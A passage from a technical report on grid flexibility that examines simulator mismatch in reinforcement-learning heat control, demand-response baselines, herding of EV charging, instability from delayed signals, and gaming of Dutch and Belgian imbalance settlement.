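| Average shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cut operating costs by 18% compared with the rule-based controller and kept temperatures slightly closer to target. In the factory it ran stably, but it cost about 4% more than the rule-based controller and its average temperature shortfall was three times as large. The factory test lasted only three days, compared with 90 in simulation, and the two controllers started it at different temperatures. Three days is too short to measure the gap reliably, but the change from clearly better to clearly worse is hard to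 dismiss.

Lademann and colleagues attribute the lost performance to the simulator's incomplete match with the plant. In a two-day check, the simulator's electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measurements. But several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers allowed, which suggests that the model was compensating for missing physics or faulty measurements. The policy had also learned to act on the simulated temperature at each three-minute step, which could be wrong even when the daily totals were accurate.

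The policy also used a poor strategy, both in simulation and in the factory. It constantly switched the heat store back and forth, never ran one of the two heat-and-power units, and made no use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may not have encouraged much later savings enough, and the discount factor gave the future too little weight. The discount factor matters a lot when steps are this short, because a day contains 480 of them. If each step reduced the weight of future rewards by 1%, a saving 24 hours away would count for less than 1% of the same saving now.

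The weaknesses in the forecasts and rewards were separate from the mismatch between the simulator and the plant, so fixing one would not have fixed the other. Telling them apart requires testing the same policy in simulation and on the plant, and comparing its actions as well as its score.

### Other field evidence

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) lists a few earlier deployments. In 19 Dutch houses, a reinforcement-learning controller with a learned model decided when heat pumps should reheat the hot water tanks. Zhang and Lam trained a policy for radiant heating in an office building on a calibrated physical model, then ran it there without further exploration. Another team found that a controller for heating and air conditioning in a test building could reach sensible behaviour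 within 10 to 20 days, with help from expert knowledge. These cases, like the Indiana house, show that reinforcement learning can run real heating equipment, but they are little evidence of how it would perform across thousands of different homes. It may not perform well, since it did worse than the default rules in the Belgian test of home-battery and car charging.

Data centres are a newer kind of flexible load. TD World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports on a London trial in which software from Emerald AI cut the power use of 96 Nvidia processors by up to 40% during more than 200 simulated grid events, without interrupting key computing tasks. In one test, it cut power by about 30% within 30 seconds. The reductions were measured on real hardware, but the article doesn't explain how the software chose which work to slow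 down, so the trial can't count as evidence for learned control.

### Ordinary reasons for under-delivery

The simplest cause of under-delivery is forecast error. A fleet can cut demand only by the amount its cars would otherwise have drawn. If the aggregator expects 1,000 cars to be charging at 7 kW and only 800 are, it can remove at most 5.6 MW instead of 7 MW, however well its controller works. In a large fleet, errors specific to individual drivers partly cancel out, but errors that affect everyone, such as a forecast that misses a holiday, do not.

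Incomplete measurements also limit the controller. In the Darmstadt heat store, hot and cool water form layers, so three temperature sensors can't measure exactly how much heat is left. A charger without data on a car's battery level has a similar problem. The controller may schedule the use of energy that isn't there, or more charging than the battery has room for.

Forecasts based on past data can be wrong when customers change their behaviour. Paying drivers to plug in raised weekly home charging by 7–9% at OVO and about 14–15% at Ohme, so a forecast trained on those drivers' earlier charging would have been too low. More frequent requests can also weaken the response. In the OVO household trials, a randomised extra turn-down event each week reduced turn-up performance by 2–3%. Sign-ups are also an imperfect measure of response. Compared with two hours' notice, day-ahead notice increased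 sign-ups for turn-up events by 44% but the actual response by only 31%.

Customers' settings and overrides determine how much of a plugged-in car's flexibility the software can use. An earlier ready time leaves fewer hours to move charging into, and an unplanned departure leaves none. OVO persuaded some drivers to accept later ready times, but the change was too small to improve the measured response. OVO's dispatched control group used about 3% less electricity at home than the undispatched group. NESO suggests that postponed charging may have left some cars partly charged when drivers unplugged in the morning, but it also found signs of a chance imbalance between the groups.

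Some failures have more ordinary causes. In late August 2025, a fault in OVO's system removed 725 customers from the trial, about 9% of those who had started in its payment groups, and the software didn't dispatch their cars during the final month. The analysts found no sign that this biased the results, but an aggregator relying on those cars for a grid service would have lost that capacity even if its forecasting and optimisation had worked correctly.

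### The disputed baseline

Nobody can observe how much electricity a household would have used without a demand response event, so its supplier has to estimate this baseline. The difference between the baseline and actual consumption counts as the delivered flexibility. British markets commonly use a method called P376, which estimates the baseline from recent consumption in the same half hours. CrowdFlex could check such baselines against control groups.

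For OVO's cars as a group, the P376 baseline overstated turn-up by 8–13% in the paid groups and understated turn-down by 9–19%. A baseline that is too low could explain both errors, because it makes an increase in demand look larger than it was and a reduction look smaller.

The errors were much larger in the household trials, because OVO followed the common practice of "clipping". It treated any response in the wrong direction as zero so as not to penalise customers. But household consumption varies a lot from day to day, so many homes use less than their baseline by chance, and clipping counts those homes while ignoring the ones that use more. If $\delta$ is the true average reduction and the baseline errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average credited reduction is

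$$\delta\,\Phi(\delta/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\delta/\sigma)$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Even when nobody responds, this gives $0.4\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.4 kW, a value chosen purely for illustration. A true reduction of 0.02 kW then earns credit for about 0.17 kW, or 8.5 times too much, while a true change of 0.05 kW earns 3.7 times too much. Those responses are close to the ones OVO measured in winter, when NESO found inflation factors of 8.2 for turn-down and 3.6 for turn-up.

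Paying only customers who opted in to an event reduced the problem. In summer 2025, OVO still paid for 48% more flexibility than the true amount, compared with 169% more if it had paid everyone. NESO has since added an option to its Demand Flexibility Service, live from April 2026, that lets some participants nominate their own baselines. This can help a site whose consumption is hard to predict from its history, but a participant that earns more from a high baseline has a reason to overstate it.

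A poor baseline can also cause errors in a learned controller or forecast. For most events, the CrowdFlex models were trained on flexibility figures calculated with the P376 baseline. A model can predict these figures accurately and still be wrong about the physical change in demand, because it has also learned the baseline's errors.

### How a shortfall becomes missing reserve

In the Balancing Mechanism, the aggregator tells NESO how much its unit expects to consume and how far it can move from that level. The control room then treats this range as available. Suppose a fleet declares 3 MW of consumption and offers to drop to 2 MW, but is really consuming only 2.4 MW. It can follow the instruction to reach 2 MW perfectly, yet demand falls by only 0.4 MW instead of the 1 MW offered. The 12% error in the Octopus trial wouldn't reveal this shortfall, because that error measures the gap between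 the fleet's power and the instructed level.

If demand doesn't fall as far as the control room needs, the imbalance remains. Automatic frequency response may cover it for a while, but that leaves less response for the next fault, and operators have to call on another power station, battery or load. These effects are inferred from how balancing works, and none of these trials recorded an incident caused by such a shortfall.

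The risk in the Octopus trial was trivial, because a 12% error on 3 MW is only 0.36 MW. NESO has since allowed up to 300 MW of such units to take part under relaxed metering rules. A 12% error on 300 MW would be 36 MW, still small next to the 1,400 MW loss that NESO already prepares for. NESO plans to monitor the accuracy of the units' forecasts, declared limits and responses, and to check whether forecast accuracy changes as fleets grow. Forecasts should become more accurate with growth if the errors are mostly individual, but not if many fleets share the same wrong forecast.

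## What happens when many controllers follow the same price?

A shared price forecast can cause trouble even when it is correct. If every controller correctly predicts that electricity will be cheapest at 1 a.m., every car charges at 1 a.m. This is called herding, when many controllers act at the same time because they follow the same signal. It can happen without a fault or an attack, because each schedule makes sense for the household that uses it.

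### How cheap schedules add up to a peak

Suppose 30 cars share a street's transformer, and each has a one-in-eight chance of charging at the evening peak, as in the earlier national estimate. If the cars charge independently, about four will be charging on average, and more than nine on only about one evening in 400. Nine cars draw 63 kW, so a transformer with that much spare capacity will nearly always be able to supply them.

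Each car now has the charging problem from earlier. It needs 14 kWh within six hours, at prices of 30, 25, 10, 8, 12 and 28 pence per kWh.

| When the 30 cars charge | Peak charging load | Average cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| All in hours three and four | 210 kW | 126p |
| Evenly over hours three to five | 140 kW | 140p |
| Evenly over hours two to five | 105 kW | 193p |
| Evenly over all six hours | 70 kW | 264p |

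Using one more hour would cut the peak by a third for an extra 14p per car. But no individual driver has a reason to pay it, because moving one car lowers the peak by only 7 kW and the price in hour four stays at 8p however many cars are charging. Every controller that minimises its own bill will therefore choose the first schedule.

Engineers express the spread as a diversity factor, the sum of the individual peaks divided by the peak of the total:

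$$D = \frac{\sum_i \max_t P_i(t)}{\max_t \sum_i P_i(t)}$$

where $P_i(t)$ is the power that car $i$ draws at time $t$. The factor is 3 when the cars spread over all six hours and 1 when they all follow the cheapest schedule, which is the lowest value it can take.

### A step the national grid would notice

In the REV project, Sygensys made a simple calculation of how much herding could change national demand, using forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric cars in Britain in 2035. If 2% of them started charging at 7 kW at the same moment, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW, which is more than the 1.4 GW loss that NESO prepares for. With today's minimum inertia, an instantaneous jump of 3.6 GW would initially pull frequency down at 0.75 Hz per second, using up the permitted 0.5 Hz in well under a second. A car that switches between charging and feeding the grid changes demand by 14 kW, so 1%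 of cars doing this together would cause a change of the same size.

This calculation is hypothetical, and nobody has observed a step of that size from car charging. The 2% assumption is modest, however, since a single popular tariff could cover more cars than that. Modern chargers can switch more closely together because those that set their clocks over the internet typically agree to within a second, whereas clocks that people set by hand can differ by several minutes. Drivers and programmers also tend to choose round times such as midnight. A changed weather forecast can also synchronize charging, without any clock, if many aggregators feed it into their scheduling software at once.

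Grid measurements show early signs of many controllers following the same price. Sygensys plotted Britain's grid frequency on the night of 2 December 2021 and found abrupt changes at midnight and at 00:30, when the price dropped on a well-known tariff for electric car owners. It cautions that the timing alone doesn't prove the tariff caused the changes.

### A new peak at one in the morning

The evidence is more detailed for local networks. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial by the University of Strathclyde and its partners in 96 households with electric cars. A commercial aggregator scheduled charging into the cheap hours of each household's tariff, typically 23:30 to 05:30. Its software optimised against prices without information about the load on local wires. The paper describes no reinforcement learning.

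The researchers simulated the network effects using measured charging data. The households were in different places, so the researchers mapped their charging onto two model neighbourhoods, one of 120 homes and one of 205. They varied the share of homes with cars from 10% to 80% and tried two transformer sizes in each neighbourhood. They placed the cars close to the transformer, far from it or at random. The homes without cars had the same basic consumption in every run.

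When few homes had electric cars, charging spread across the night and had little effect. Once about 20% of homes had them, a distinct peak formed around 01:00, when the aggregator's price was lowest. This night peak was roughly as high as the usual evening peak when between 20% and 30% of homes had electric cars, and consistently higher beyond 30%. At its largest, it was 2.4 times the evening peak in the smaller neighbourhood with the smaller transformer, and 4.0 times in the other cases. The simulations also showed new voltage dips in the early morning and larger voltage differences between the three phases.

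The 30% threshold was the same in all twelve combinations of neighbourhood, transformer and car placement, so Samende and colleagues suggest it could be a universal concern. But the twelve results are far from independent, because moving a car along the street barely changes how much power it draws, and every run used the same aggregator and charging data from the same 96 homes. A fleet with different software or a different tariff could have a different threshold.

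The highest ratios deserve more caution than the threshold. In the larger neighbourhood, 80% of homes is 164 cars, so the simulation presumably used some households' data more than once, which would make the cars look more alike than they are. At the 30% threshold, it needed only about 62 cars. This threshold also fits the earlier estimate that 30 cars charging at once would roughly double the load of a 100-house street.

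A higher peak undermines the usual planning assumption that a network able to handle evening demand can also handle demand at night. It does not always cause an overload, because some transformers have plenty of spare capacity.

### What a random delay can and can't do

British law uses random delays to keep chargers from all starting at once. Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a private charger by default delays each start or change of power by a random time of up to 10 minutes. It must also be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be adjustable over the network. The UK Government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, intended to replace these rules, keep both figures and extend the requirement to electric heating and home batteries.

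Suppose a million 7 kW chargers are set to start when the same cheap period begins. If they all started at once, they would immediately add 7 GW of demand. If their starts were spread evenly over 10 minutes, demand would rise by 700 MW a minute. Over 30 minutes, it would rise by 233 MW a minute.

For comparison, Sygensys cites an event in which three interconnectors, the cables that link Britain to neighbouring grids, changed their flows at the same time. Their combined flow shifted by about 2,050 MW at up to 275 MW a minute, and frequency moved just outside its operational limits. Britain's ordinary morning rise in demand can reach 10 GW an hour, or about 167 MW a minute, but control room staff expect it. A 30-minute delay would thus bring the million chargers into a range that operators have experience with, while the default 10-minute delay would not.

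Even the longer delay leaves the peak where it was. If every car charges for a time $d$ and the delays are spread evenly up to a maximum $\tau$, the highest combined load of $N$ chargers is

$$P_{\text{peak}} = N P_{\max} \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\tau}\right)$$

If each car needs a two-hour charge and the maximum delay is 10 minutes, all the cars charge at the same time for an hour and 50 minutes. With a maximum delay of 30 minutes, they overlap for an hour and a half. Halving the peak would require spreading the start times over four hours. A delay of minutes can therefore protect frequency, which reacts within seconds, but it does very little to protect a transformer that heats up over hours.

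Owners can also cancel the delay. Sygensys points out that it doesn't cover a timer inside the car, and that a charger can't prevent a car from stopping. Policymakers based the 10-minute limit on what they thought drivers would accept, rather than on an analysis of what the grid needs. BEAMA, a British manufacturers' trade association, wants the government to minimise the delays.

A more important exception applies to aggregators. Under the draft regulations, the delay does not operate while a load controller (an organisation that creates, changes or times the signals that adjust consumers' appliances) is directly controlling the device to provide flexibility. This makes sense for services that must respond quickly, but the aggregator's own software then has to spread out its commands. The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the consultation on the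 draft, describes the aim as a delay "in aggregate" where there is a risk of herding.

Some aggregators already handle random delays centrally. ev.energy, which scheduled the cars in the Strathclyde trial, offers to apply them on its platform so that charger manufacturers don't have to. It is also working on controlled ramp rates, which would suit the grid better because a larger fleet would take longer to start, rather than ramping up more steeply as it does with a fixed delay. Interconnectors already have ramp limits, because their operators would otherwise also change flows as soon as prices change.

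### When the national price is wrong for the street

Spreading starts over a few minutes can't help if the price attracts too much demand to one place. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, a 2025 paper by Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, examines this problem in the Netherlands. Energy companies there submit schedules in advance and pay or receive an imbalance price for any deviation. The system operator publishes balancing prices close to real time. Companies may deliberately deviate from their schedules to earn the imbalance price when doing so should help the system, which is called passive balancing.

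Dutch operators recorded unexpected peaks at several substations between mid-2023 and early 2024, some lasting for hours. Nguyen and colleagues name passive balancing as one possible cause, along with poor forecasts and balancing services that local operators can't see. The records therefore don't show how much herding contributed to the peaks.

To isolate the effect, the researchers simulated companies charging fleets of electric cars on a model of a real network in the northern Netherlands. Each company bought electricity a day ahead, then used a conventional optimiser to revise its charging every 15 minutes as imbalance prices changed. The companies knew their customers' driving plans perfectly, and the cars could not feed power back to the grid.

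On several nights, the country had surplus electricity and the imbalance price was strongly negative, so companies earned money by increasing their charging. They all reacted at once, which helped absorb the national surplus but overloaded a line at around 1 and 2 a.m. Over a simulated year with real prices, such overloads occurred for about 86 hours in total, spread over 94 days.

Cutting demand can also overload the network. On a sunny day, a district full of solar panels may already be exporting as much power as its connection allows. If the country is short of power elsewhere, the imbalance price rewards companies for charging fewer cars. Charging fewer cars in this district leaves more solar power to export, which overloads the connection. A rule that treats lower demand as always safe for the network would allow this overload.

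### Local prices, capacity bands and direct coordination

Nguyen and colleagues propose changing the imbalance price only where and when it causes congestion. The local network operator would forecast congestion for the next two quarter-hours and warn the companies affected. In those areas, companies would no longer earn the usual reward for deviating to help the national system. Passive balancing would continue elsewhere.

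In a three-day example, this removed every overload and cost the companies 8% of their profit, compared with 16% if the change applied everywhere. Over the full year, the more effective version cut the time with overloads by only about 15%, from 86 to 73 hours, and reduced profits by about 1.8%. One possible reason is that the mechanism only discourages deviations from schedules. If companies face the same day-ahead prices, their original schedules may already have too many cars charging on the line at once.

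Full local pricing goes further by including the state of the local network in the ordinary electricity price. It can be efficient, but households on a weak network would pay more for something they can't control. Walsh (2025) raises the same objection in *Enabling aggregators to deploy battery capacity for congestion management*, a thesis written at the Dutch supplier Frank Energie about home batteries that follow national imbalance prices. Dutch network operators fear overloaded transformers and have proposed banning battery dispatch during fixed hours.

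Walsh instead favours a local flexibility market, in which the network operator pays aggregators to change their plans at a particular place and time. He compared this with local prices, variable network charges and temporary limits on each connection. He relied on interviews, existing research and ratings of high, medium or low, and did not run a trial or simulate overloads. A local market would also have the baseline problem described in the previous section. Worse, an aggregator could profit by planning a peak and then being paid to remove it.

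Staggered prices are a simpler alternative. A supplier can give different customers different cheap hours, so that their cars charge one group after another. If some hours are much more valuable than others, the supplier would need to rotate the groups or compensate customers who get the worse hours. When the cheap period has one flat price, staggering the start times costs nothing. A car that needs two hours of charging in a six-hour window can start at any point in the first four hours for the same price. Choosing each car's start at random within those four hours halves the peak compared with starting every car at once. Optimisation software often finds several equally cheap schedules, and a default such as "start as early as possible" can unintentionally make many cars charge at the same time.

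Samende and colleagues propose a capacity band for each aggregator. The local network operator allocates a maximum power based on past demand and current network conditions, and divides it into four zones:

- Below 40% of the allocation, demand is low.
- Between 40% and 70%, it is ideal.
- Between 70% and 100%, it is high.
- Above 100%, it counts as a critical overload.

The aggregator earns a fixed fee for each kWh below its allocation and a bonus for improving its diversity factor. The operator can withhold part of the payment if the aggregator exceeds its allocation, but may choose not to when the network has spare capacity.

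The 30-car example shows how much the boundaries matter. If the aggregator had an allocation of 150 kW, staying below that limit would cost about 138p per car, 12p more than the cheapest schedule. Staying in the ideal zone, which ends at 105 kW, would cost 193p. The aggregator would have no financial reason to aim for the ideal zone unless the bonus covered the extra 55p per car. Samende and colleagues describe how the scheme would fit into their trial system, but they report no measured reduction in peaks and leave real-time use of the scheme to future work.

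Direct coordination removes the need to guess how controllers will react to a payment. One controller can schedule charging for all the cars on a transformer so that their total load stays within the transformer's limit, as the simulated policy for 600 charging ports did. This is harder when several aggregators have customers on the same street, because none of them sees the total load. They would have to share their plans with the network operator or another neutral party, which could then divide the available capacity.

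The operator could also try to coordinate the controllers by adjusting prices repeatedly before charging begins. It would collect their plans, raise the price in crowded hours and ask for new plans. In the example, adding 2p to hour three and 4p to hour four would make hours three, four and five cost the same. But equal prices don't determine how many cars choose each hour, and if the addition to hour four is slightly too large, every car leaves that hour. This method therefore still needs a limit on quantities or a random choice at the end. If prices and loads instead react to each other during operation, the controllers can repeatedly overshoot together, as happens in balancing markets.

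Limits on total power protect a street transformer more dependably than prices do, because they directly restrict the load that damages it. Prices can then help allocate the available capacity among cars.

### Do better forecasts help?

Better price forecasts can strengthen herding. Suppose one hour will cost 8p per kWh and another 12p, and each car's controller chooses the hour it expects to be cheaper. If the errors in the predicted price difference are independent across cars and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of cars that choose the cheaper hour is $\Phi(4/\sigma)$. This share is about 69% when $\sigma$ is 8p, 84% when it is 4p, and 98% when it is 2p. The remaining cars charge in the more expensive hour, which costs their owners more but helps the network by spreading demand.

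If every controller uses the same forecast, they all choose the same hour, and even that accidental spread disappears. With a forecast error of 4p, they would all choose the more expensive hour on about 16% of nights. A more accurate forecast would lower bills but not the peak. Real cars have different departure times and battery levels, so fewer of them would charge in the same hour than in this example.

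Nguyen and colleagues say that Dutch imbalance prices are hard to predict, so companies may respond more cautiously in practice than in the simulation, which would reduce congestion. If that is right, better price forecasts could make companies less cautious. The study didn't test this, and the Strathclyde trial didn't compare forecasts of different quality.

Forecasts of network load are more useful when someone uses them to set a limit or a local price than when the operator just sends them to every controller. A network operator needs to know that a transformer will be overloaded before it can reduce an aggregator's allocation. But if every controller receives a forecast of high load at 1 a.m. and shifts its demand to 3 a.m., the peak shifts to 3 a.m.

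Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the simulator leaves out the other cars. Training on one household with fixed prices never exposes a policy to the peak that a million copies of it would create, and its reward does not penalize that peak. Even copies trained together with a shared penalty for overloads need something to make them act differently in identical situations, such as a random element or an assigned time slot.

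## When does a fast response make the grid less stable?

Some signals, such as an imbalance price or the grid's frequency, change when loads react to them, whereas a shared tariff stays the same however many cars respond. Controllers that use old readings of these changing signals may keep correcting a shortage after it has ended, which creates a surplus, and then correct the surplus too late as well.

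### Correcting an old reading

Suppose a grid is persistently short of 100 MW, and a fleet of loads always cuts its demand by $k$ times the last reading. If $x_n$ is the shortage at reading $n$, the next reading is

$$x_{n+1} = 100 - k\,x_n$$

With $k = 0.5$, the readings are 100, 50, 75 and 62.5 MW, and they eventually settle at about 67 MW. With $k = 1.2$, they are 100, −20, 124 and −48.8 MW (a negative number means a surplus), and the swings keep growing. Each reading is on the opposite side of the resting point, $100/(1+k)$, from the previous one and $k$ times as far from it, so the swings die out only if $k$ is below 1.

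In practice, the swings stop growing when the fleet reaches the limit of how much it can change its demand. If that limit is 300 MW in either direction, a response with $k = 1.2$ eventually turns a steady 100 MW imbalance into one that keeps alternating between a surplus of 200 MW and a shortage of 340 MW.

A fleet that keeps $k$ below 1 always leaves more than half of the shortage in place. To remove all of it, controllers can adjust their existing response each minute by a share $g$ of the latest reading they have, which is $m$ minutes old:

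$$x_{n+1} = x_n - g\,x_{n-m}$$

The response has to be gentler when the data are older. The shortage disappears for any $g$ between 0 and 2 if the reading is current, but $g$ must stay below 0.62 if the reading is two minutes old and below 0.28 if it is five minutes old. A battery can easily exceed these limits, while a power station that takes a quarter of an hour to change its output hardly can.

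### What Dutch companies see, and what they earn

Passive balancing relies on delayed data of this kind. Every minute, TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, publishes the reserve power it is requesting in each direction and the most extreme prices of the active bids. According to *Balance delta*, TenneT's public page for these data, a delay of a few minutes is unavoidable. Each line is a snapshot, whereas TenneT settles payments on four-second data. A company can therefore see roughly which way the country is out of balance, but not the final price it will receive for the quarter-hour.

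The imbalance price depends on the "regulation state" of the quarter-hour. If TenneT requests only extra power, the state is +1, and companies with a surplus receive the high price of that power. If it requests only reductions, the state is −1, and companies settle at the price of those reductions, which can be negative. State 2 generally means that TenneT had to regulate in both directions without a steady trend. Two prices then apply: companies with a shortage pay the higher one, and companies with a surplus receive the lower one (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*). A battery that discharges to relieve a shortage can therefore lose its reward because other batteries did the same.

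### Swings of up to 1 GW

In November 2024, TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 GW in the reserve power it was using. It attributed them to companies' very large and fast reactions to published data, and warned that they "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". Lips and Lens (2025), in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, repeat this warning and note that nobody outside the companies knows how their control software makes decisions. The oscillations therefore show that overreaction has occurred, but not whether learned controllers contributed to it.

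Home batteries played some part, though it is unclear how much of the 1 GW came from them rather than from larger batteries. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025), a master's thesis on the Dutch aggregator Zonneplan, links the sudden, simultaneous spread of passive balancing to both the oscillations and a high number of quarter-hours in state 2. Zonneplan's revenue from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging became more expensive and partly because of state 2.

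Lips and Lens list four changes that TenneT made:

- It lengthened the delay of the published data from two minutes to five, at least temporarily.
- It increased the amount of reserve.
- It redesigned the controller that activates automatic reserve.
- It limited how fast equipment may change its power, to 20% of capacity per minute.

The longer delay is the most questionable of these. TenneT wanted to make companies less certain of the outcome, which should make them more cautious. But in the simple model above, the response to five-minute-old data must be less than half as strong as the response to two-minute-old data for the grid to remain stable. Companies already close to the limit would have to become much more cautious just to offset the extra delay.

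Another approach is to bring the batteries into the reserve market, where TenneT tells each participant how much power to deliver. Van Rooij simulated three ways for Zonneplan to bid there. The best one based its bids on day-ahead prices and earned more than passive balancing throughout January 2024 to March 2025. If real bids earn as much as the simulated ones, aggregators have a commercial reason to give up passive balancing, which contributed to the swings.

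### Two companies and one shortage

Even companies that learn from experience may keep overreacting. Lips and Lens simulated a 200 MW power plant failure and two companies that could each respond with 150 MW. A company that responds alone earns a gain $g$ (not the correction share above). If both respond, they overshoot by 100 MW and each loses $l$.

If one company responds with probability $p$, the other does equally well by responding or staying out when

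$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

If both companies behave this way, they overshoot with probability $p^2$. With slow equipment, German pricing and a decision ten minutes after the failure, $p$ is 0.71, so about half of these games end in an overshoot. Two other equilibria avoid overshoot because one company always responds and the other never does, but the companies need some way to settle which one responds.

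Lips and Lens simulated companies that played the game repeatedly and adjusted their choices according to the payoffs they had received and, in some runs, the payoffs they had missed. The table shows how often both companies responded after learning, averaged over 27 combinations of learning settings.

| Decision made | German pricing, fast equipment | German pricing, slow equipment | Dutch pricing, fast equipment | Dutch pricing, slow equipment |
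|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute after the failure | 15.6% | 17.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| 10 minutes after the failure | 24.9% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 23.1% |

The timing of the decision matters most. Under German pricing with fast equipment, the loss from responding together is about one and a half times the gain from responding alone if the companies decide after one minute, but less than half the gain if they decide after ten. Waiting therefore makes responding less risky. TenneT's longer data delay could push decisions later into the quarter-hour, which is a second reason to doubt it. Dutch pricing does somewhat better than German pricing because it uses the most extreme reserve price in the quarter-hour rather than an average, so companies can gain or lose more.

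The companies overshot slightly more often with slow equipment, which takes five minutes to reach full power, than with fast equipment, which takes 15 seconds. But the swings in reserve power were gentler with slow equipment. TenneT's limit on the rate of change may therefore still help overall, because the size of the swings matters as well as their frequency.

Lips and Lens's results suggest that overreaction depends on how much randomness companies keep in their choices, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that it is inherent to passive balancing. The averages in the table come from companies that always kept some randomness. When the companies always chose the action that had worked best so far, overshoots fell below 1%, because one company usually did the balancing and the other stayed out. Still, some randomness seems realistic for both people and learned controllers, and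 with certain learning settings more than half of the games ended in an overshoot. Letting companies communicate and take turns could solve the problem for two players. It would be harder with dozens of aggregators, and the study didn't test that.

### How much passive balancing is useful?

Belgium's experience shows why grid operators don't ban passive balancing. After the country introduced a single imbalance price in 2012, about 500 MW of combined heat and power plants, many in greenhouses, began responding to it and provided up to 200 MW of support in real time. In *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) credit passive balancing with helping to keep Belgium's contracted reserves stable from 2012 to 2024, while its wind and solar capacity grew 4.5-fold. They also report that Germany, which doesn't formally allow passive balancing,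 halved its reserves as wind and solar grew sixfold. Research attributes much of the German result to better forecasts and short-term trading, so factors other than passive balancing may explain part of the Belgian result too.

Adding batteries that respond to prices can lower balancing costs up to a point, then raise them. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding such batteries, using Belgian data for 2023. Each battery charged below one price and discharged above another, with both thresholds fitted to 2022 prices. The first 200 MW cut the operator's balancing costs by about 12.5%. Beyond that, the batteries increasingly overcorrected imbalances, and the operator had to use reserves to offset them. From 450 MW, total costs were higher than without the extra batteries.

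At that point the batteries were still profitable, so their owners would have had no financial reason to stop. Most of the problem would also not show up in settlement records. As more batteries joined, minute-to-minute imbalances grew, but the 15-minute averages hardly changed because shortages and surpluses within each quarter-hour cancelled out.

Changing the price formula helped only a little. Belgium's current formula can let a small amount of expensive reserve set the price for the whole quarter-hour. A volume-weighted alternative produced fewer extremes and gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards, but costs still rose as more batteries joined. The simulation probably overstates how often overshoots occur, because each battery reacts without accounting for the others. But Tolstrup and colleagues describe real behaviour that could make swings worse. Batteries can wait until the last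 minutes of the quarter-hour, when the price is more certain, and then act at high power, since delivering the same energy in five minutes instead of fifteen takes three times the power. Elia, the Belgian operator, is considering ramp limits for batteries and plans to publish price forecasts to guide their reactions.

### Making an imbalance worse to earn more

The operator balances the grid every few seconds but pays for energy over 15-minute periods, which makes deliberate gaming possible. Karimi Madahi and colleagues used an optimiser with perfect foresight to find the most profitable minute-by-minute schedule for a 10 MW battery, with its total energy for the quarter-hour fixed in advance.

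In one case from March 2023, Belgium had a surplus of electricity and the price was negative, so the battery earned money by charging, at an average of 2.6 MW. The optimiser made it discharge at full power for one minute, when the operator was already using the most reserve to absorb the surplus. This pushed the price for the whole quarter-hour from −€85 to −€351 per MWh. The paper gives the extra profit as €693, but charging at 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour takes only 0.65 MWh, so the price change would add about €173.

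In another case, steady charging at 8.9 MW would have turned a small national surplus into a shortage and cost the battery's owner €305. The optimiser instead discharged the battery in the first minute, which triggered a slower type of reserve that stayed active until the end of the quarter-hour. As a result, the owner made a profit of €195.

These results are theoretical, and Karimi Madahi and colleagues present no evidence that any company has done this. Real traders don't know the next 15 minutes in advance. But if a learned controller were rewarded only for profit and its simulator included the battery's effect on the price, nothing in its training would discourage such a strategy. Shorter settlement periods, such as five minutes, would leave less time to make up for the harmful minute. Another proposed remedy would count how many minutes a company spent helping the grid. The price formula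 also matters, because one extreme bid has more effect when it sets the price alone than when it enters an average. A formula with strong incentives, like the Dutch one, can therefore discourage accidental overshoots but make deliberate gaming more profitable.

### Cars that follow the grid's frequency

Frequency response doesn't use a price signal; instead, a charger, or a remote controller acting for it, measures the grid's frequency and changes the car's power in proportion to its deviation from the nominal value. This is a fixed rule rather than machine learning, but its effect on stability also depends on how old the measurement is when the power changes.

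Car batteries can switch very quickly in principle, but the full delay between a control signal and the power response can be much longer. Zecchino, Prostejovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale provision of frequency control via V2G*, tested commercial 10 kW two-way chargers. The most likely response time was 4.0 seconds with a local controller and 7.0 seconds with an aggregator's remote control system. The study tested only one type of charger, and newer equipment may be faster.

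A standard result for delayed feedback shows how much delay is acceptable. If the fleet changes its power by $K$ megawatts for each hertz of deviation after a delay $\tau$, and nothing else responds, swings die out only if

$$\tau < \frac{\pi E}{f_0 K}$$

where $E$ is again the stored energy and $f_0$ the normal frequency. Halving the stored energy or doubling the response halves the acceptable delay. For the Danish island of Bornholm when it is cut off from the mainland, the study's simplified model has about 390 megajoules of stored energy and 10 MW of response per hertz. The limit is then about 2.4 seconds, so neither of the two measured setups could safely provide all the island's response.

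Generators that respond promptly relax this limit. In their own simplified model, Zecchino and colleagues found the grid stable at any delay as long as cars provided less than half of the response. They then checked this in a detailed simulation of Bornholm's network, with 450 cars replacing a diesel generator and providing 45% of the response. A 2 MW wind turbine failed, and the outcome depended on the cars' delay:

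- At 1 second, frequency settled faster than with the diesel generator.
- At 4 seconds, it oscillated but settled.
- At 7 seconds, the oscillations took much longer to fade.
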